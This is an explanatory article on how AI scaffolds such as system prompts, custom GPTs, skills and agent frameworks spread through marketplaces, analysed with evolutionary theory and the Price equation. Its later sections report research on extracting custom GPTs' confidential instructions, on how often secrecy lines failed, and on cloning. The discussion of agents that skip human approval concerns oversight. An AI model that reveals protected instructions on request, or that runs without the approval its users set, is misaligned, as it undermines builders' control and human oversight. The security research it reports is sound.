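# Marketplace selection on system prompts, custom GPTs and agent scaffolds

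## What is a scaffold, and where do scaffolds compete for users?

An AI assistant consists of a trained model and the text and software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that don't change when someone writes a prompt or installs an agent. The scaffold is everything else that shapes what the system does: prompts, tools, memory, permissions and control code. Many programmers call it a "harness" instead.

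People choose, copy, edit and share scaffolds, often through public sites that rank them by popularity. A few scaffolds reach millions of users, and many disappear. Marketplace selection is the idea that this process might work like natural selection. Some properties of AI systems would become common because users kept copying the scaffolds that had them, even though the models' weights stayed the same.

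### One model in two scaffolds

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports from real software projects. An agent gets the project's files, tries to repair the bug, and passes or fails on the benchmark's tests. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave these tasks to seven models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and ran each model inside three coding agents.

The research program mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines, gives DeepSeek's model a single tool, a command line. To read a file, the model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the output to the end of the conversation. The program never trims the conversation, so the attempt ends if the conversation outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

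Inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same model starts with a long system prompt and has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. When the conversation grows too long, the software compacts it so the work can continue. A permission system controls what the agent may run and when a human must approve.

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent are built very differently, but they fix about the same number of bugs. Liu and Han set aside the hardest tasks and a few that they could not run or score. On the remaining 445, DeepSeek's model passed 82.7% and 84.0% in two runs under Claude Code, and 82.7% and 80.9% in two runs under mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks across comparisons, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Costs differed more. Depending on the model, the most expensive scaffold cost anywhere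 from under 10% more than the cheapest to three or four times as much.

Other measurements suggest that the scaffold matters more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds on the same benchmark changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and ranks scaffold choice as the biggest single influence on performance. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which tested seven scaffolds with three models, also reports that success rates vary substantially between scaffolds running the same model. Liu and Han object that most such comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, although scores from ten runs of the same set-up can differ by as much as 6 points. Some of the gaps also come from poor connections between the scaffold and the benchmark. In one study they cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full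 one.

Liu and Han have the better control, but they also found exceptions in which the scaffold did affect success. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower under OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, than under either alternative. The lower scores coincided with replies that hit the output limit and that OpenCode did not continue. The scaffold also matters a lot when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to a window of 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and changed how the scaffold shortened old tool output and responded to stalled work. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

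Given a capable model with a large context window, popular coding agents often complete much the same work. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found the same pattern on command-line tasks, where pass rates were within 8 points of each other but tokens per solved task varied 40-fold. They link the gap to turns in which the agent neither edits a file nor issues a new command. Anyone supervising the agent has to wait through these turns. If agents differ little in competence, people probably choose between them on other grounds, such as price, ease of installation, or how often the agent interrupts them. Traits that have little to do with how well an agent works then have plenty of room to spread.

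### The parts people copy

The simplest part of a scaffold is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. It is plain text, so anyone who can see it can copy it exactly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) mentions power users who, before there was a store for prompts, kept lists of them and pasted them into ChatGPT by hand.

A custom GPT packages that habit. It is a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured for a purpose and can share. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, it can contain:

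- instructions, which set its behaviour, tone, goals and boundaries;
- conversation starters, the example prompts that a visitor sees first;
- knowledge, meaning files that it can consult when answering;
- capabilities, such as web search or image generation;
- actions, which connect it to outside services through interfaces that the builder defines, or else apps, which connect it through tools that the user has linked.

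The programmer Simon Willison's first impression of custom GPTs was that they were "ChatGPT in a trench coat", though the combination of features later won him over somewhat (Willison, 2023, *Exploring GPTs*). The builder of a custom GPT does not change the model's weights, but when OpenAI retires a model, it moves the GPTs that ran on it to a similar current one. A custom GPT can therefore stay in use after the model its builder tested it on is retired.

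A skill is a folder that an agent loads when it is relevant to a task. The folder contains a file named SKILL.md and often scripts. The file starts with front matter, a few lines of metadata that include a name and a description, followed by the body, which contains the instructions. At first the agent sees only the metadata of each installed skill. If a description fits the task, the agent loads the body into the conversation, and it opens or runs the scripts only when the instructions require it. Loading skills in stages keeps a large collection from filling the context window.

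*SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill as a tuple *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*). *C* is the applicability condition, which takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if not. *π* is the policy, which maps observations and history to the next action or to another skill. *T* is the termination condition, and *R* is the interface, which specifies the skill's name, its parameters and what it returns. In a typical SKILL.md, the description serves as *C*, and the body and scripts supply *π*. *T* is often just a sentence in the body, or missing. The survey does not count a bare prompt template as a skill because it has no *C* or *T*.

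They also cite a benchmark result that helps explain why people copy skills instead of having agents write their own. On that benchmark, human-curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3.

An instruction file tells an agent how to behave in a project or as a persona. Common examples for software projects are AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the rules files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Unlike a skill, an instruction file generally applies to all the work in its project or folder. It is stored with the project's other files, so anyone who copies the project also gets the instruction file, whether or not they wanted it.

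The largest part is the agent framework, the software that lets a model act in steps with tools. Usage varies here. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, reserve "framework" for libraries that developers build agents from, but the word commonly covers finished programs such as AutoGPT or OpenClaw as well. Their study of the source code of eleven coding agents finds seven subsystems in each:

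- the loop that alternates between calling the model and carrying out its actions;
- the connection to the model's provider;
- the tools;
- memory and context management;
- safety and permissions;
- the coordination of sub-agents;
- the slots for extensions.

A scaffold's code comes with settings. The most important for safety are the autonomy default, which is what an agent may do without asking a human if nobody has changed its settings, and the sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, programs and networks the agent can reach.

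Rival products also copy from each other. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same agents three months apart and found that OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) word for word. Codex had also added an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings. Nine of the eleven systems read SKILL.md files, so a skill written for one agent can be used in most of the others, though possibly under different permissions.

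### Stores, registries and their popularity signals

The GPT Store is OpenAI's public catalogue of custom GPTs, built into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* reports that users had made over 3 million custom GPTs in the two months before it opened. The store had a community leaderboard, categories such as writing and programming, and GPTs that OpenAI's staff featured. Listings later showed a rating and a rough count of conversations. OpenAI also planned to pay US builders according to how much people used their GPTs. *OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom ChatGPT Apps* (2024), from the trade site Voicebot.ai, likens this plan to the one at Poe, Quora's chatbot app. The article also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on launch day that he expected useful GPTs but thought that "probably 'everything is waifus' (anime-style girlfriends) runs away with it".

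Other places list different parts of the scaffold and count different things. A registry is a site that lists scaffold parts for others to install.

| Place | What it lists | Popularity signal | What the signal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | Custom GPTs | Conversation counts, ratings | Use and approval of the listed original |
| FlowGPT, Poe, Coze, Character.AI | Prompts, bots and characters | Mostly usage counts, likes or followers | Use and approval of the listed original |
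| GitHub | Framework code, instruction files, skills | Stars | A click of interest |
| GitHub | The same | Forks | A copy of the whole project |
| ClawHub, skills.sh | Skills | Install or download counts | A copy on someone's machine |
| ChatGPT's Plugin Directory | Plugins, which can bundle skills and apps | Ranking | Continued use after installation |

These numbers measure different things. A custom GPT with a million conversations may have hundreds of imitators or none. An install count goes up even if the agent never loads the skill. A GitHub star takes one click, and the person who gave it may never run the program. Forks come closest to counting copies, but many are left untouched. The last signal in the table is probably the most informative. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 21 August 2026, plugin rankings on web and mobile now favour plugins that people keep using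 after installing them.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It runs on the user's computer or a rented server, and the user gives it orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can handle email and calendars, browse the web, and use almost any online service the user connects.

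OpenClaw is almost pure scaffold, since users connect it to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another developer, or run one locally. DeepLearning.AI's article *Agents Unleashed* lists the text files that hold its memory and character: SOUL.md contains the rules for the agent's behaviour, IDENTITY.md describes the agent, USER.md describes its owner, TOOLS.md covers its tools, and HEARTBEAT.md tells it when and how to connect to applications. Both the user and the agent can edit these files, so a persona copied from a stranger may later change without any human rewriting it. OpenClaw comes with dozens of skills, and its public registry, ClawHub, offers others contributed by users.

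A post on the forum Hacker News drew attention to OpenClaw in late January 2026, and within days the project had 2 million visitors. By 2 March its GitHub page showed 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks. Some of that attention was for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened at the same time and filled with OpenClaw agents. It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the software's own merits.

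### Timeline

- **6 November 2023:** OpenAI introduces custom GPTs.
- **10 January 2024:** The GPT Store opens to paying ChatGPT users.
- **Late 2025:** Public registries for skills begin to appear. Steinberger publishes the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November.
- **January to March 2026:** OpenClaw takes off, changing its name twice in the last week of January.
- **9 July 2026:** OpenAI opens the Plugin Directory in ChatGPT.
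- **By 18 August 2026:** Personal ChatGPT accounts can no longer create or publish new custom GPTs. The exact day is unclear, but a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quotes the rule on that date. OpenAI announced in September that it would retire custom GPTs altogether.

### Why safety researchers care

Developers and outside testers mostly test the safety of a model, either directly or in a scaffold they chose. The public uses the same model in scaffolds that strangers wrote and others copied, so a good test result may not carry over. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites several earlier findings that suggest this. Yin and colleagues tested agents on 750 tasks in simulated physical settings and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. Rosser and Foerster used an evolutionary search to look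 for safer multi-agent scaffolds and reported a 79.4% improvement. Their search deliberately selected for safety, whereas users who pick an agent from a leaderboard select for whatever they like, which won't necessarily improve safety.

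## When does popularity amount to natural selection?

A user who picks an agent from a leaderboard has selected it in the everyday sense, which *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995) distinguishes from Darwin's. In the everyday sense, someone takes a subset out of a set, as a shopper takes the best apples from a crate. In Darwin's sense, the resulting set consists of offspring, which may differ from their parents. A download chart shows that people are picking scaffolds, but natural selection also requires that they make new scaffolds from the ones they pick, and that the new ones resemble the old.

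### Lewontin's three conditions

The best-known test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity).

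As worded, the heredity condition requires fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, average height rises in the next generation even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Lewontin's later versions require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait. The table uses that wording, which suits scaffolds better.

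| Condition | System prompt | Skill | Framework default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Several wordings exist for the same job | Several skills exist for the same task, with different instructions or scripts | Frameworks, forks or shared settings files differ in what the agent may do unasked |
| Heredity | The pasted text keeps the trait | The copied folder keeps the trait | The fork or copied settings file keeps the default |
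| Reproduction that depends on the trait | People paste one wording more often because of what it makes the model do | People copy one skill more often because of how it works | People adopt or fork one framework more often because of its default |

Prompts and skills easily meet the conditions on variation and heredity. Defaults meet them less easily, because everyone who installs the same version of a framework starts with the same default, and selection can't act among those installs until users change their settings. Anyone studying defaults therefore has to compare rival frameworks, forks of one framework, or the configurations that users share. There are far fewer frameworks than skills, which makes it harder to tell a pattern from a coincidence.

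The last row is the difficult one for all three. A person can install a skill without reading the line that tells the agent to skip approval, and the skill may then spread widely for reasons unrelated to that line.

Lewontin's principles do not require genes. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and mentioned cultural inheritance as one that would work. The principles do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still evolve if one divides faster. Similarly, registries have no fixed number of places, so a cautious skill can lose share to a permissive one while the number of copies of both increases.

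According to Godfrey-Smith, new variants need not arise at random, and biologists attach no theoretical importance to the line between natural and artificial selection. Copies need not be exact either. Offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. Human choice and inexact copying therefore don't disqualify a marketplace. But these criteria are easy to meet, and Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that many ordinary product markets would meet them.

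### What counts as reproduction?

The number of offspring an animal has is usually obvious, but someone has to decide whether a scaffold's offspring are copies of the text, installs, forks or hours of use. The invented figures below, for four versions of a coding skill in their first month, show how much depends on that decision.

| Version | Installs | Forks | Files into which people pasted its text | Hours of use |
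|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Start | 10,000 | 40 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Toolkit | 3,000 | 600 | 200 | 9,000 |
| Checklist | 800 | 30 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Night Shift | 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 40,000 |

Each version is fittest by a different measure. Quick Start has an appealing name, but most people abandon it. Developers like to build on Toolkit. Checklist is ten good lines that fit into any instruction file. Night Shift has few users, but they leave it running overnight.

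Researchers who study culture also have to choose how to measure fitness, and Price's theory leaves that choice to them. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) gives the example of a populist policy that appeals at first hearing but doesn't survive discussion, so its fitness is high by the first measure and low by the second. One of Price's own examples treats Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition* as selection among paintings, with the number of bars of music for each painting as its fitness.

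For scaffolds, reproduction is probably best defined as making a new, separately editable copy from an identifiable source. Pasting a prompt, forking a repository and installing a skill folder all count, though most installed copies are never copied again. A conversation with a custom GPT does not count, because the user is talking to the original.

Hours of use are a worse measure of reproduction, partly because they can depend directly on the trait under study. An agent that never waits for approval can work through the night and accumulate more hours than a cautious agent with the same number of users, even if nobody prefers it. Hours are still the better measure of how often the public encounters a given behaviour.

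The speed of copying matters as well as the number of copies. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, but one type splits faster. If the fast type takes one day and the slow type two, then after four days one fast individual has become 16 and one slow individual has become 4, although every parent had two offspring. Similarly, a prompt that people repost within hours will spread faster than one that gets the same number of reposts over a month.

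Deletion can also change the mix of skills without any copying. If a registry removes 500 permissive skills, the share of cautious ones rises. Godfrey-Smith counts such culling as at most a fragment of natural selection, because no reproduction has taken place.

### The Price equation

Suppose that someone has settled on a definition of reproduction and knows which copy came from which original. The Price equation then divides the change in a trait into a part due to differences in copying and a part due to changes made along the way. The idea goes back to Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*. One common form is:

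Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the value of the trait in one original. Here z = 1 for an agent configuration that skips approval and z = 0 for one that asks.
- z̄ is the average of z. With values of 0 and 1, it is simply the permissive share.
- Δz̄ is the average among the copies minus the average among the originals.
- w is the fitness of one original, meaning the number of copies that people take from it, and w̄ is the average of w.
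- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive if originals with a higher z get more copies.
- Δz is the average trait value among one original's copies, minus the original's own value. It is zero if the copies are faithful.
- E is the average over all originals, so E(wΔz) gives more weight to changes in the originals with many copies.

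The derivation is short. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, starts by defining q as the share of originals that belong to a given type, and q′ as the share of copies that *come from* that type, whatever the copies look like afterwards. If z′ is the average trait value of those copies, then, summing over types:

Δz̄ = Σq′z′ − Σqz = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

Because q′ = qw/w̄, the sum containing (q′ − q) equals Cov(w, z)/w̄, the selection term. The sum containing (z′ − z) equals E(wΔz)/w̄, the transmission term, which covers all changes in the trait between original and copy.

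In a hypothetical marketplace, people share 100 agent configurations. 40 skip approval and 60 ask for it, so the permissive share is 0.40. Users make 3 copies of each permissive configuration and 2 of each cautious one. That gives 120 copies of each type and an average fitness of 240 / 100 = 2.4. The average of w times z is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the covariance is 1.2 − (2.4 × 0.4) = 0.24. Dividing by the average fitness gives a selection term of 0.24 / 2.4 = 0.10. If every copy were exact, the permissive share would rise from 0.40 to 0.50.

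But adopters change things. Suppose they turn approval on in 20% of the permissive copies and turn it off in 5% of the cautious ones. Then Δz is −0.20 for permissive originals and +0.05 for cautious ones, and:

E(wΔz)/w̄ = (0.4 × 3 × −0.20 + 0.6 × 2 × 0.05)/2.4 = −0.18/2.4 = −0.075

Transmission reverses three quarters of the increase from selection, leaving the permissive share at 0.425. A direct count gives the same share, since 96 copies are still permissive and 6 have become permissive, for a total of 102 out of 240.

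If adopters tightened 25% of the permissive copies instead of 20%, the permissive share would stay at 0.40. Permissive configurations would still get 50% more copies than cautious ones, and most copies would still resemble their originals, so all three of Lewontin's conditions would hold even though the share did not change. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar biological example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a trait with a heritability of 0.74 does not change across generations because offspring tend to have lower values of it than their parents. If adopters tightened 30% of the permissive copies, the permissive share would fall to 0.375 even though selection still favoured permissive configurations.

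The calculation also assumes that only the copies count at the end. If the 100 originals stay in use unchanged, each counts as one more descendant of itself, and the final share is 142 out of 340, or about 0.418.

Some biologists dismiss the equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that both sides express the same quantity, but replies that a good rearrangement can still reveal something. Forecasting with the equation requires the further assumption that the rates of copying and editing stay the same. With exact copying, the permissive share would then go from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.69 in three rounds and eventually approach 1. With modest editing by users, at rates of 20% tightening and 5% loosening, it would instead level off at 0.50.

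Transmission can also produce a trend without selection. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones, and measured the songs' complexity by how unpredictable they were. In the first version, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, they preferred singers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs got simpler anyway. The graphs of average complexity look almost identical in all three versions.

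A rising share of permissive agents would be just as ambiguous. People might copy permissive configurations more often than restrictive ones, or they might copy both equally, then get tired of approving commands and switch approval off. The permissive configurations may not even have a common ancestor, since two programmers who have never seen each other's files can easily both write "don't ask before running tests". Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) argue in *Culture without copying or selection* that people can maintain a tradition by repeatedly transforming what they encounter in the same direction.

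Nettle suspects that transmission accounts for much of the change in human culture, because people rarely reproduce a song or story faithfully and usually have some other purpose when they try. This is less of a concern for scaffolds, because a computer copies a file exactly, while a singer has to reconstruct a song from memory. Δz stays at zero until somebody edits the file. The concern is greater for prompts that people rewrite in their own words. Only measurement can settle how often users edit the skills they copy.

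### Drift, designers and hitchhiking

A positive selection term does not prove that the trait helped. The term is a covariance, which would be the same whether users liked permissive agents or those agents became popular by chance. Price's verbal definition of selection, however, excludes luck. He remarked that a housewife who bought "Selected Eggs" would object if she learned they had been selected at random.

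*Drift* is change through this kind of luck. Suppose that nobody cares about approval settings when copying from the 100 configurations. If users make 240 copies and choose the source of each at random, the permissive share among the copies will reach 0.50 only about 0.1% of the time. If publicity instead leads users to copy only 10 of the configurations, picked at random, and each gets 24 of the 240 copies, the permissive share will reach 0.50 about 36% of the time.

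Real marketplaces are probably closer to the publicity case, since a high place on a chart brings more users. OpenClaw took off after a post on Hacker News, and a different post might have put another agent's defaults on all those machines. A million installs of one framework are therefore weak evidence about any of its particular traits. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent successes, which may be very small.

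Godfrey-Smith reports that the philosopher Samir Okasha has proposed separating luck from selection by splitting each individual's fitness into its expected number of offspring and a chance deviation, then calculating the covariance of each part with the trait. Godfrey-Smith objects that an individual can also have exactly the expected number of offspring by accident. He prefers to require that differences in the trait be part of the reason for differences in reproduction. Okasha's method is also hard to apply to scaffolds, because nobody can rerun OpenClaw's launch many times to estimate its expected number of users.

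*Designer change* occurs when whoever controls a scaffold changes it for all its users at once. Suppose nobody copies any configurations, but a company that maintains 10 of the 60 cautious ones ships an update that switches approval off. The permissive share rises from 0.40 to 0.50. If each configuration counts as its own descendant, every w equals 1, the covariance is zero, and all of the 0.10 change is in the transmission term. OpenAI also made designer changes when it moved custom GPTs off retired models, since a GPT's behaviour could change without anyone copying or editing it.

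Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* compares evolution with learning by trial and error. When an animal repeats a behaviour that worked, something in its brain has registered the good result and generated the behaviour again. The earlier behaviour did not itself produce the later one. A company that adjusts a default in response to usage statistics is doing much the same thing.

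Selection may still occur if a company loosens its framework's default because a rival gained users that way. The default then spreads by imitation, but the population under selection is a few dozen frameworks rather than millions of installs. Version histories can help distinguish a designer's change, which appears as a jump on a release date, from a change that spreads through copying, which should be more gradual.

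A trait *hitchhikes* when it spreads because it comes bundled with something people want. Price's example is a prospector who collects mineral samples that look rich in gold. If silver tends to occur with gold, the collection also ends up rich in silver, even though the prospector could not see the silver.

For example, suppose users of the 100 configurations care only about whether the agent works with their phone's messaging app. They make 5 copies of each configuration that does and 1 copy of each that doesn't. Half of the permissive configurations have the feature (20 of 40), but only a quarter of the cautious ones do (15 of 60). Permissive configurations again average 3 copies and cautious ones 2, so the selection term is still 0.10, even though approval settings didn't influence anyone's choice.

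Hitchhiking is easier to detect than drift if someone has recorded the other features. Permissive and cautious configurations get 5 copies each if they have messaging and 1 each if they don't, so the apparent advantage of permissive settings disappears once messaging is accounted for. If permissive settings are common only because they come with messaging, a developer could offer messaging with approval switched on and lose no users, but that developer should expect to lose some if people choose an agent because it doesn't interrupt them.

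### How Darwinian is a marketplace?

Even where users' preferences do drive the copying, the process may resemble biological evolution only loosely. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed treating this as a matter of degree. A Darwinian population, in his minimal sense, needs heritable variation that affects reproduction. Paradigm cases have further features that let selection build complicated adaptations, and marginal cases lack some of them. Abrantes, in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, lists the dimensions that Godfrey-Smith uses to place a population. Five of them apply fairly directly to scaffolds:

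- The fidelity of inheritance (H) is very high when people copy files, and lower when they rewrite a prompt from memory.
- The abundance of variation (V) is high for prompts and skills, and low for framework defaults.
- Continuity (C) is high if small changes in a variant make small differences to its success. Scaffolds may score poorly here, since a slip in a skill's description can stop agents from ever loading it.
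- The dependence of success on intrinsic properties (S) falls when a variant owes its popularity to a famous author or a place on the front page.
- Reproductive competition (α) is the degree to which one variant's success reduces another's. It is weak among skills, because a user can install dozens, and probably stronger among frameworks.

Human foresight makes marketplaces a more marginal case of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich consider it the most important difference between the evolution of AI systems and paradigm cases. In their account, people both direct the variation and guide the selection. An engineer who understands roughly why an agent fails does not have to try changes at random. Lewontin's conditions still hold in such a case, but selection explains less of the result because the engineer did much of the design work before anyone copied the agent.

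People guide selection less consistently. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people favour the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. A company that tests ten prompts and keeps the best is selecting methodically. A user who installs whichever agent is least annoying is practising unconscious selection, and such users may be shifting the balance between permissive and cautious agents without having any view about it. Which kinds of trait this favours is a separate dispute, and the answer depends partly on how much control people keep.

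Deliberate editing also weakens the analogy. Cells copy DNA with about one error per ten billion base pairs or fewer, and those errors provide variation for evolution. Errors in copying files are, in practice, even rarer, so nearly all new variants come from someone who wanted a change. That person can alter twenty things at once or start over. Boudry and Friederich contrast such large changes with the small steps in paradigm cases of natural selection.

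Edits also pass on what people have learned, as in Lamarckian inheritance. In Lo and Zhao's model (*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, 2026), a population that relies on selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour is rare at the start. If individuals can learn and pass on their improvements, the initial rarity no longer matters. Adaptation is faster still when agents generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, provided that learning is effective enough.

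The example of the 100 configurations shows the same contrast. If one configuration in 10,000 were permissive, and users made three exact copies of each permissive configuration for every two of each cautious one, permissive configurations would take 23 rounds of copying to reach half the total. Users who thought of the idea independently could change their settings the same afternoon. Copying explains more about the spread of traits that are hard to reinvent, such as a long and well-tested script, than about the spread of "skip approval", which is very easy to reinvent.

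Blending material from several sources makes it hard to say what descends from what. The Price equation can handle a few sources because, as Frank notes, a descendant with several ancestors can count as a fraction of a descendant for each. So if someone builds an instruction file from two others, each might get credit for half a descendant. The fractions become arbitrary once there are twenty sources, or when a language model writes the file after training on thousands of similar ones. Nettle cites Godfrey-Smith's view that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. Separate lineages can also blend, as when OpenAI's Codex adopted the vocabulary for hooks from its rival Claude Code.

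Whether behaviours form lineages depends on how people choose them. Godfrey-Smith, in Abrantes's account, compares three rules. People who imitate their most successful neighbour create lineages, because each new behaviour has one parent. People who adopt whatever is most common around them do not, because no particular instance was the source. People who work out the best response to their situation do not create lineages either. A user who installs the top skill from a registry may be following the crowd, but still takes one specific folder with a known author and version. Registries therefore keep lineages traceable under a rule that normally wouldn't create them, at least until users start combining skills.

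The evolutionary view can still be useful. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes three nested kinds of population model, from broadest to narrowest: evolutionary, selectional and replicative. A researcher can track changes in the frequency of a trait without assuming that selection causes them, and can study selection without assuming faithful replication. Skill folders and forks are good candidates for a replicative model, but prompts that people paraphrase may suit only the broader kinds.

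Selection can also matter when every new idea comes from a human designer, because it can make the designs that people build on more common. *Evolution and Natural Selection* explains that selection did not produce the last mutation that an eye required, but had made the precursors common, so there were many more places where that mutation could occur. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* reports that Godfrey-Smith extends this argument to culture, even where people copy intelligently. A programmer who wants to add a feature to an agent will often start from a framework that already has many users, and will keep any default that causes no trouble.

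## How were custom GPTs copied, and were the popular ones safer?

Researchers have studied the GPT Store more closely than most scaffold marketplaces, but OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, so nobody can repeat the measurements. Nearly all of them date from late 2023 to early 2025, when custom GPTs ran on GPT-4 and its immediate successors. The rates below would probably differ on current models.

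### Recovering the instructions

A custom GPT reproduces, in the sense used above, when someone makes a new GPT from its text. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which followed the store for eight months, found that the data behind a GPT's page left the instructions blank for everyone except the builder. But the model received the instructions as input and would usually output them when a user asked.

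*A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took the 10,000 GPTs with the most conversations in February 2024, of which 7,706 were still public, and recovered the instructions of 89.8%. Its first and simplest attempt worked on 87%. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recovered 92% from a sample of 1,000 that spring, and *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) recovered 92.9%. The most persistent effort, *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), recovered the instructions of 98.8% of 10,000 GPTs between July and October 2024.

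Other parts of a GPT were harder to take. Zhang's team could usually list the names of uploaded files, but got their contents from only 12.7% of the GPTs that had them. They got details of outside services from 40% of the GPTs that used them. These limits were little obstacle to copying most GPTs, because only 34% had uploaded files and 2.6% used outside services. For most, the instructions were nearly everything the builder had added.

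GPTs rebuilt from copied instructions behaved much like the originals. Wei and colleagues rebuilt 50 GPTs from recovered instructions and asked each original and its copy the same everyday questions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the original's answers and the copy's averaged 0.814. Two answers from the same original averaged 0.825, so the copies' answers differed from the originals' only slightly more than the originals' own answers differed from each other.

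Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test to distinguish copying a GPT's behaviour from copying its name. They compared each of three GPTs with a copy made from its instructions and with an unrelated GPT that had a similar name and purpose. When asked what they did, the copies gave answers with a word-based similarity to the original's of 0.82 to 0.87, while the unrelated GPTs scored 0.17 to 0.42. The three copies also revealed their instructions as readily as the originals did, so they were just as open to being copied.

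Some builders tried to prevent this by telling the model to keep its instructions secret. Wei and colleagues found such lines in about a fifth of the GPTs they tested, but 77.5% of those GPTs still revealed their instructions after a basic attempt. Longer protective passages, with examples of what to refuse, worked better. Wei's team also noticed that some GPTs left out the protective lines when they revealed the rest. A copy built from such a reply would have the useful instructions without the protection. In the Price equation, this would appear as a negative transmission term for secrecy, even if users copied GPTs with and without protective lines equally often.

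Builders seem to have copied the lines meant to prevent copying from one GPT to another, separately from the rest of the prompt. In one week of March 2024, Zhang and colleagues found seven popular GPTs that refused with the same words, "Sorry, bro! Not possible.", and 17 that gave another identical evasive reply. Wei and colleagues quote the "Sorry bro" refusal as a typical one from their own tests. It is the most recognisable piece of copied text in these studies, and many builders probably didn't think of it independently.

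### How much copying took place?

Builders could copy almost any GPT, but the studies found few who published their copies. Among the 7,706 GPTs, Zhang and colleagues found 45 (0.6%) whose instructions closely matched another's, and 91 (1.2%) with a looser threshold. Some of these were one builder's own variants, such as one GPT that translated into English and another that translated into Chinese. Copying also occurred near the top of the charts. In March 2024, the GPTs ranked third and eighth in one category had identical instructions.

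Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, looked across 785,129 apps in six stores. They compared the apps' descriptions and instructions, first for exact matches and then for near matches, using this formula:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

Two prompts counted as near-identical if their similarity score was above 0.95. For two 1,000-character prompts, that means turning one into the other takes fewer than 50 edits, each inserting, deleting or replacing one character. Another method compared meaning instead of characters.

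Most of the 9,575 reported cases of cloning involved copying an app's public description. In total, 8,765 apps had the same description as another app, and only 1,058 had the same instructions.

| Store | Apps | Identical descriptions | Identical instructions | Near-identical instructions, among those compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 662,294 | 7,570 | 36 | 22 of 10,358 (0.2%) |
| FlowGPT | 34,271 | 944 | 784 | 1,396 of 23,906 (5.8%) |
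| Poe | 16,544 | 210 | 185 | 188 of 5,177 (3.6%) |
| Coze | 51,912 | 0 | 33 | 23 of 1,429 (1.6%) |
| Character.AI | 7,048 | 40 | 20 | 13 of 1,674 (0.8%) |
| Cici | 13,060 | 1 | 1 | None compared |

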